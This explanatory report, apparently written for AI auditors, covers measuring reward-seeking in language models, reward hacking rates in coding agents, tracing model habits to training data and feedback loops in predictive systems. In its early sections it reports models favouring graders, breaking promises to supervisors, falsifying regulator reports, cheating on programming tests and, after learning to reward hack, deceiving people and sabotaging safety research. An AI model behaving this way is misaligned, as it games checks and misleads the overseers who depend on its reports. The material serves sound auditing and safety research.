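The main test uses style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. It sets the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The researchers included the law because they expected a model writing code to give it the least weight. Each copy of the model trains on roughly 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about one of these alternatives.

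#### Checking the measurement on models with known habits

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models whose preferences they knew. They had trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. On three other sets of tasks, though, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suggest that the original model already favoured the grader and that the training to please users hadn't fully worked. This is plausible, since the training did shift the model's preference towards the users, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

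A better test came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had separately trained two models that cheat on programming tests. On one of the style features, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheats. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi did. The documents didn't mention cheating, so the increase suggests that the models had learned a general tendency to favour graders as well as specific ways to cheat.

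#### What happened to o3 during training

The researchers then measured four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run. This run trained the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions.

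Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader generally grew during training, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, one might expect the gap between users and EU law to grow too. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on short tasks but weaker or uncertain on some of the longer ones, which are closer to how people use coding agents.

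A further test examined honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
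|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one copy, the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. In the other, their preferences were swapped. The late checkpoint kept its promise when the grader wanted honesty, but mostly broke it when the leadership did. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

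The documents about a grader that rewards finished tasks don't seem to have made the late checkpoint more dishonest, since it was already breaking the promise at close to the same rate before it read anything. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty then brought the rate down to 9%. The checkpoint may have already learned from its training that graders reward finished tasks.

For an auditor, the 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because an evaluator who saw only the 9% would conclude that the model was fairly honest, when its honesty depended on who was rewarding it.

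#### How far to trust the result

A large gap is better evidence than a small one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results became reliable, and some models that could state the new belief when asked still failed to use it in their work. A gap near zero on an unfamiliar model could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

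This makes the first attempt to repeat the study hard to interpret. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The o3 finding comes from a single training run, so the failure to reproduce it elsewhere is at least a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

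Other models provide some supporting evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. A model can think about a grader and then ignore it, so such results show only that the model is aware of its grader, as the researchers note in their summary.

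The test also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. Approval may be the model's final goal, or the model may be protecting some other goal by avoiding changes to its behaviour. Both would look the same during grading but could lead to different behaviour without it.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking because working out what the grader will reward helps a model score well under almost any reward signal. Variety in training could strengthen this effect. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind earns extra reward on 1% of them, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn it on all of them. If the developer adds more kinds of task without adding more training, the model gets less practice at each trick but as much as before at the general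 habit.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in how common the reasoning is at the start multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make any trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They report testing it on several training set-ups and argue that such measurements offer a way to test claims about training that now rest mostly on qualitative arguments.

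If variety does favour reward-seeking in large training runs, this complicates the remedy that worked in CoinRun, where a few levels with a randomly placed coin taught the agent to go for the coin. Those levels separated the intended goal from "run to the right" because the two earn different rewards once the coin moves. But the intended goal and "do what the grader rewards" earn the same reward unless the grader rewards the wrong thing, in which case training favours the reward-seeker.

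Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap repeatedly during training. A sudden rise could warn developers that the grader has begun to reward something the model recognises as unintended. Nobody has yet shown that the warning would come early enough to be useful.

### How often current models game their graders

Reward hacking is a behaviour, so it is easier to count than reward-seeking, which is a motive. Neither implies the other. A model may repeat one narrow trick without considering its grader, and a reward-seeker will behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

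Rogero collects recent measurements, mostly of coding agents. The table shows three, by the evaluator METR, the coding-tool company Cursor and the research group Transluce.

| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of a set of programming tasks | Tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts |
| Cursor, June 2026 | 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a public programming benchmark | 63% of successful runs had retrieved a known solution |
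| Transluce, August 2026 | Real coding sessions with users | Nearly 2% contained severe cheating |

These percentages aren't comparable, because each is a share of something different. METR counted attempts, including those that failed, while Cursor counted only successes. Difficult test tasks also give a model more reason to cheat than most everyday requests. Transluce's figure is closest to what a user would experience, but it includes only flagrant or highly consequential cases, such as seriously misreporting whether the work was done, and milder cases were more common. None of the three covers the models released since September 2026.

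It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero found that they mostly do in Cursor's report and on one other benchmark, although OpenAI's models were an exception in the first and Anthropic's in the second. On a third benchmark, more capable models cheated less. Some models that behave well on standard tasks start cheating on harder versions, so the answer may depend on how difficult the tasks are for each model. An auditor should include tasks that the system can barely do or can't do at all.

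Telling a model not to reward hack doesn't reliably prevent it. In a METR test from 2025, a model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Newer models may respond differently, but an auditor should measure the effect of such an instruction before relying on it.

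Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave in other ways. Rogero cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a check limited to ordinary conversation would have missed it.

Frequent cheating also makes a system's other scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and METR did not consider the results a reliable measure of the model's ability. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks but cheats on 30 of those. Its dashboard shows a 50% success rate, although it completed only 20% of the tasks without cheating. It might have passed some of the 30 without cheating too, so its true success rate is between 20%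 and 50%. To narrow that range, the auditor has to close the loophole and rerun those 30 tasks.

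## Tracing a habit back to the training data that caused it

In November 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often. Users had complained that a new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, the increase didn't look especially alarming.

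Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation looked at which conversations they came from. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of the rest (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

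OpenAI used that ratio to decide where to look, but the prompt alone might have explained it. The investigators next had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because goblins belong in some tasks, such as fantasy stories, which might earn high rewards for other reasons. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher than those without.

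OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without it. During training, the rate of goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond it. The investigators also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5. Such data can include text written by earlier models. They identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

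OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates, so a 175% rise could mean going from 4 responses in a million to 11, or from 4 in a thousand to 11. It also leaves out the number of datasets and how much higher the scores were. If goblins had no effect on the reward, about half the datasets would favour them by chance. A figure of 76.2% could mean 16 of 21 datasets, and a result that high would occur by chance in about one audit in 75. It could also mean 762 of 1,000, which would almost never occur by chance.

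The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin" either. Answers that use it are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those. Scoring each answer again with the goblin swapped for something plainer would separate the two explanations.

The most important omission is a comparison of the same model trained with and without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it doesn't report running this test. The evidence that the reward encouraged the habit is still fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence about how much the habit spread directly from the reward and how much through the copied examples.

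### Searching the training data for matching text

The easiest habit to trace is the use of a distinctive word or phrase, because an auditor can search the training data for it. The non-profit Ai2 publishes all the training data for its OLMo family of language models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

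The tool is fast because Ai2 builds an index beforehand that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion sorted entries takes about 43 comparisons. The tool looks for the longest passages of a response that appear word for word in the data and keeps the rarest ones. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them with BM25, a standard search-engine score based on shared words. Finding the passages and documents took 4.46 seconds on average for a response of about 458 tokens, on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models.

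Liu and colleagues caution that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the output. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them. Matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and found it ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match. Habits such as flattery or overconfidence have no fixed wording to search for.

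### Estimating the influence of each example

An *influence function* estimates how a model's behaviour would change if training had left out one example, whatever words the example contains. For a training example *z* and a query *z*′, such as an answer that shows the habit, the score is

I(*z*, *z*′) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(*z*) is a list with one number per weight, showing how the loss on *z* would change if that weight rose slightly. ∇L(*z*′) is the same kind of list for the query. The symbol ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them. H is the *Hessian*, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the contribution of directions in which the loss curves sharply, because a single example can't move the weights far in those directions. A positive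 score means that training on *z* made *z*′ more likely.

Suppose a model has two weights and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (2, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, H⁻¹ divides the first entry by ten, so A's score falls to 0.2 and B becomes the more influential example.

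The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approximations. GradSim ignores curvature, TrackStar estimates it from how gradients vary together, and K-FAC builds it from much smaller matrices for each layer. All three work on compressed gradients. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes a common form of compression, which randomly projects each gradient into a much shorter list that can be stored and reused for later queries.

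The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which large models rarely reach. It also scores examples one at a time. If a thousand examples all teach the same habit, each may get a low score, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

To test the approximations, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the queries that only the first models got right. A good method should rank the removed sentences highly for those queries. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results were among the removed sentences. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and 35% for facts. Some of the other results were still relevant, since "The boy hurt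 his knee" may help a model learn reflexives.

K-FAC was the most consistent of the three. But BM25, which only compares words, got reflexives right every time, so it makes sense for an auditor to try a word search first. These figures come from subtracting the scores for an incorrect sentence from the scores for the correct one. For reflexives, scoring only the correct sentence wasn't enough. An auditor tracing goblins could likewise subtract the scores for the same answer without the goblin.

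Different attribution methods can identify different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. Auditors should list their methods, like their definitions of success, before they see any results.

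Faster methods may work as well. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) replace the query with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. They found that a simplified version, which uses a basic classifier called a *probe*, performed comparably to influence functions and was more than ten times faster.

### Screening data before training

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Developers can use persona vectors to screen data before training a model on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract a persona vector from only a description of the trait. The software typically has the model write answers with and without the trait, then compares the average activations. Training examples whose activations point strongly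 in the vector's direction are likely to strengthen the trait.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, use a probe to score documents in a similar way:

*s*(*x*) = ŵᵀ(*h*(*x*) − μ)

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's average activation on document *x*, μ is the average over all documents, and ŵ is the direction that best separates invented answers that show the behaviour from those that don't.

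This requires someone to name the trait first. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a broader search of preference data. Goodfire runs pairs of preferred and rejected answers through a model and records which concepts the model detects in each. It uses these records to predict what *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) will strengthen. DPO trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Movva and colleagues' regression shows what raters favoured, while Goodfire's method tries to predict what a particular model will learn from their choices.

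Goodfire reports an R² of 0.9, meaning that its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the models learned. Its main dataset was Dolci, a set of roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train recent OLMo models. Some preferred answers complied with dangerous requests presented as fiction, and training on the pairs made models more willing to do the same. The search also found that the data encouraged made-up links and praise for nonsensical physics theories. One cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond, a pattern that auditors would be unlikely to test for.

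As a check, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in the training data, and a model trained on that data brought up goblins in about half its responses. The method found and removed this habit, but it only partly removed the made-up links and the physics flattery. Goodfire sells this technology, and a habit that affects half of all responses is easier to find than most natural faults, so an independent test on subtler habits would be useful. Goodfire also needed open access to the individual preferred and rejected answers, intermediate versions of the model and reproducible training recipes (Ai2, 2026).

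### Retraining without the suspected data

Search, influence scores and screening can only identify data that may have caused a habit. To show that the data did cause it, the auditor has to retrain the model without that data and see whether the habit weakens. Having less data can itself change behaviour, so the auditor also trains a control model with the same number of random examples removed.

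Rosser and Lee first ran this test on a fault they had planted. They mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| Method of choosing | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
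| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The influence function removed more of the risky examples than comparing activations did, but it reduced harmful answers much less. Counting correctly identified examples is therefore a poor substitute for retraining. The language model may have done so well partly because all the bad examples were about money.

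The researchers then studied seven habits that nobody had planted, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked as most responsible, and retrained. Only refusals of harmful requests fell clearly more than they did when random examples were removed. About 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

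Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The habits may be taught a little at a time by all the data, or the model may already have them as part of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out. They favour the second, partly because training on coding problems alone produced all the habits except refusal, though some were weaker. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Persona vectors taken from early in OLMo 3's pretraining, when the model was learning to predict ordinary text, could still steer the finished model.

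The test was limited because Rosser and Lee used about 1% of the original fine-tuning data, and their model gave a usable assistant-style answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for the published model. If removing the suspected data doesn't remove the habit, other training data could still be the cause. An auditor should check whether the model had the habit before the suspected stage and, if it did, look at earlier data.

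It also helps to run the test in reverse. When Rosser and Lee took the coding-only data and added the examples they had linked to refusal, refusals returned, which is good evidence that those examples can teach refusal.

Retraining a large model from the beginning usually takes too much computation to be practical. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 32 billion weights and 4.6 trillion tokens, that is about 9 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 600,000 hours on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The auditor needs at least two such runs, and preferably more, because results vary with the random starting conditions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a smaller-scale study of how language models learn grammar, still needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its influence scores by retraining.

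By comparison, Rosser and Lee's influence scores took about two hours to compute on eight GPUs, but they covered only a small sample. Scoring the full fine-tuning set would take perhaps 100 times as long.

Repeating only the suspected stage of training takes less compute than repeating all of it. The fine-tuning and preference data for OLMo 2's 32-billion-weight model come to 1.6 billion tokens, less than 0.04% of its training data. Goodfire used this approach after a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted appeared in OLMo 2 models during DPO. The researchers ranked the preference pairs by how likely they seemed to have caused the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the version of the model saved just before that stage. OpenAI could test its goblin explanation similarly by repeating one stage of reinforcement learning with and without the Nerdy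 reward.

### When the data never mention the trait

All searches by content assume that the responsible data resemble the habit. *Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, violates that assumption. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A *teacher* model gets a system prompt such as "You love owls" and continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains more than numbers. They then fine-tune a *student*, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the numbers, with the system prompt left out. The student often names owls when asked for its favourite animal.

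Later studies disagreed about when this happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only when they trained a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student with a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%.

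Feng and colleagues corrected part of this result by choosing the best learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each adapter. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, the student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. Full training could also pass on the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found the effect under full training in a small model. The effect therefore occurs without adapters, although they make it much stronger.

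The transfer is strongest between copies of the same model. Tang and colleagues compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the two models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of the students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

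Replications have gone beyond favourite animals and lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the transfer of animal preferences in eight new fine-tuning tasks and reports a method that can detect and prevent it without harming task performance. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students became better at counting letters after training on a more capable teacher's text. In the most successful version, accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

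Some of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved 40–92% of the transfer in one family of small models and 5–36% in another. An auditor could compare these frequencies with those of an unbiased model, but the comparison would show only that the data are unusual, not which trait they carry.

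Ordinary text can also carry hidden preferences. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. A language model that has been told what the preference is then removes any answer that shows even a subtle sign of it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues note that later investigations found faint traces in the remaining text that people and models could often recognise, so imperfect filtering may explain part of the result.

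An auditor needs to know which model wrote each part of the training data, as well as what the data contain. If a model suspected of passing on the habit has the same habit itself and shares a base model with the audited model, the auditor can retrain the audited model without any of the suspected model's text, however harmless it looks.

### When narrow data change behaviour broadly

In *emergent misalignment*, the harmful data are visible but concern a different subject from the resulting behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's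 team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, although a search for insecure code would have flagged both datasets equally.

That contrast doesn't always appear. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-weight model, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5–8.0%. The broader effect has replicated more widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on risky financial data and raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

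Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate rises from *r* to *r*′, they score the change as

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. The extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen's adapters didn't reach the part of the model that combines information across tokens in 48 of its 64 layers, which may have limited what it learned. The researchers trained each combination only once.

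The usual eight questions can also fail to detect the change. Averaged across the models, training on insecure code raised the discrimination score by 0.18 but gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, so an auditor who relied on them would have cleared the dataset.

One explanation is that narrow data strengthen a persona the model already has. Nadaf identified directions in the original model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and blocked them during fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have prevented more than the broad change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions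 before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

An auditor who finds broad misbehaviour should consider datasets on unrelated subjects as possible causes, especially those with consistently bad advice or careless work. Removing a whole dataset and repeating the fine-tuning is a better test than searching for examples of the misbehaviour, since the training data may not contain any.

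## Checking whether the system's own outputs shape its next training data

Removing the data that taught a system a habit may not stop the habit for long if the deployed system keeps producing more such data. This *feedback loop* differs from a slowly moving baseline, which can absorb a fault that began elsewhere, because the system causes part of the change it later learns from. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data may have got there this way, through text written by earlier models.

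To look for a loop, the auditor traces the path from a decision to the next training run:

| System | Decision | Effect on people | What enters the records | What retraining uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Send a patrol to a district | Officers find crimes there | Crimes in patrolled districts | Crime counts |
| Lending | Charge a risky customer more | The loan is harder to repay | Defaults | Defaults as labels |
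| Video feed | Show one video and not another | People can click only on what they see | Clicks | Clicks as labels |
| Chatbot | Write a text | Somebody publishes it | Web pages | The next web crawl |

The auditor then looks for evidence of each step, such as whether the retraining program reads the database that patrols fill. The table contains two kinds of loop, which need different tests. Patrols and video feeds determine which outcomes anybody sees, while a high interest rate changes the outcome itself.

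### Two districts and one patrol

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the first kind of loop to a simple model. Each day, one officer visits district A or district B. If the records so far contain *n*_A crimes in A and *n*_B in B, the officer goes to A with probability

*n*_A / (*n*_A + *n*_B)

When the officer visits district A, they find a crime with probability λ_A and add it to the records. No crime is recorded that day in the district without a patrol.

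Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a value drawn from a Beta(60, 40) distribution. That value is 60% on average and has only about a 2% chance of being 50% or less. Collecting more data doesn't help, because new records arrive in proportion to the patrols each district already gets. An officer who chose districts by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the rates are equal.

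Even a slight difference in the rates makes the outcome more extreme. With crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B has 52% of the crime, but its share of patrols tends towards 100% because visits to B produce new records a little faster, and those records bring more visits.

This result describes the very long run. From an even start, B's records would have to grow roughly 30-billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols. Patrols concentrate much faster if the rates are further apart or if the software discards old records, as the commercial system PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with 1% of the records disappearing each day. The assumed crime rates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier district, but over 1,000 days the simulation moved towards sending all patrols there.

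Their correction changes the records before the software reads them. If 90% of patrols go to A, it discards 90% of the crimes that officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. Suppose officers make 1,000 visits and find a crime on 10% of visits in either district. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the correction keeps about nine of each. A less wasteful version, called Horvitz–Thompson estimation, keeps every record but divides each district's count by the probability of a visit there, giving 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. In the simulations, the model's estimates moved towards the true rates when it used the corrected records.

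Reports from residents also weaken the loop, since people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the basic model, giving those reports half the weight would leave the busier Oakland district with about 60% of patrols, which is still somewhat too many. Both remedies depend on the records reflecting true crime rates once patrols are accounted for. If officers stop people more readily in A, the corrected figures will still exaggerate crime there.

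### What the Oakland study observed and what it simulated

Lum and Isaac had already demonstrated a feedback loop using police data in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They looked at where Oakland's police had recorded drug crimes, and estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics. They then simulated which places PredPol's published algorithm would have flagged on each day of 2011.

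Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Using these arrest records, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

That result involves no feedback loop, because the algorithm's choices had not yet changed the records. To add one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data used for the following days' predictions. The predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra records but not how many real patrols would create.

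Critics objected that people don't always take drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. This is right, because the second simulation doesn't use those estimates. Critics also pointed out that PredPol didn't predict drug crime. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none of the company's actual predictions. It adds that independent reviews are scarce because the makers of such software have not released their raw data.

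### When a model fits the data it causes

The second kind of loop, in which a decision changes the outcome, can be harder to notice because every record may be accurate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a framework that covers it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In this framework they come from *D*(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with weights θ. Each round of retraining finds the best fit to the data that the previous model caused:

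θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

Here *Z* is a case and ℓ is the loss. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ_S)

Retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the weights, γ is the least curvature the loss has, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model by a factor of at most εβ/γ.

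Without this condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers fill it. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road, and it is clear again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any assumption fails, and the loss of a large neural network generally lacks the required curvature. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) drops the assumption about how smoothly data respond to the model by letting an institution choose at random among several models.

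A small example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, shows why a settled model can still be a problem. Suppose a bank charges more to customers it considers risky, and their chance of default is

0.70 + 0.2 × (predicted chance − 0.50)

If the bank first predicts that 50% of these borrowers will default, 70% do. It retrains, predicts 70%, and charges more, and 74% default. The next predictions are 74% and 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the actual default rate. The bank's accuracy checks on live data then look perfect, although its own prices cause five points of that default rate.

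*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) says that a stable model "appears optimal" on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would cause. That model isn't necessarily better for customers. In this example, with squared error as the loss, it predicts 0.83 and raises the default rate to 77%, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. An auditor therefore has to compare what happens to people under different decisions, as well as how well each model predicts.

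### Using random decisions to detect a loop

The most direct way to see the outcomes that a system's decisions hide is to make a small share of those decisions at random. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. It approves the 6,000 with the best scores and would normally reject the rest. For the audit, it approves each of the other 4,000 with a probability of 5% and records that probability.

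| Score | Applications | Chance of approval | Loans | Defaults | Weight of each loan | Estimated defaults if all had loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 100% | 6,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Low | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 24 | 20 | 480 |
| All | 10,000 | | 6,200 | 324 | | 780 |

The weight is 1 divided by the chance of approval. The default rate is 5.2% (324/6,200) without weights and 7.8% with them. The weighted figure estimates the rate among all applicants. In the random sample, only 12% of the low-scoring group defaulted (95% interval, about 8% to 17%), so if the model had predicted 30% for them, its prediction would have been far too high. The lender could not have learned this from its ordinary records, because they contain no loans to people with low scores.

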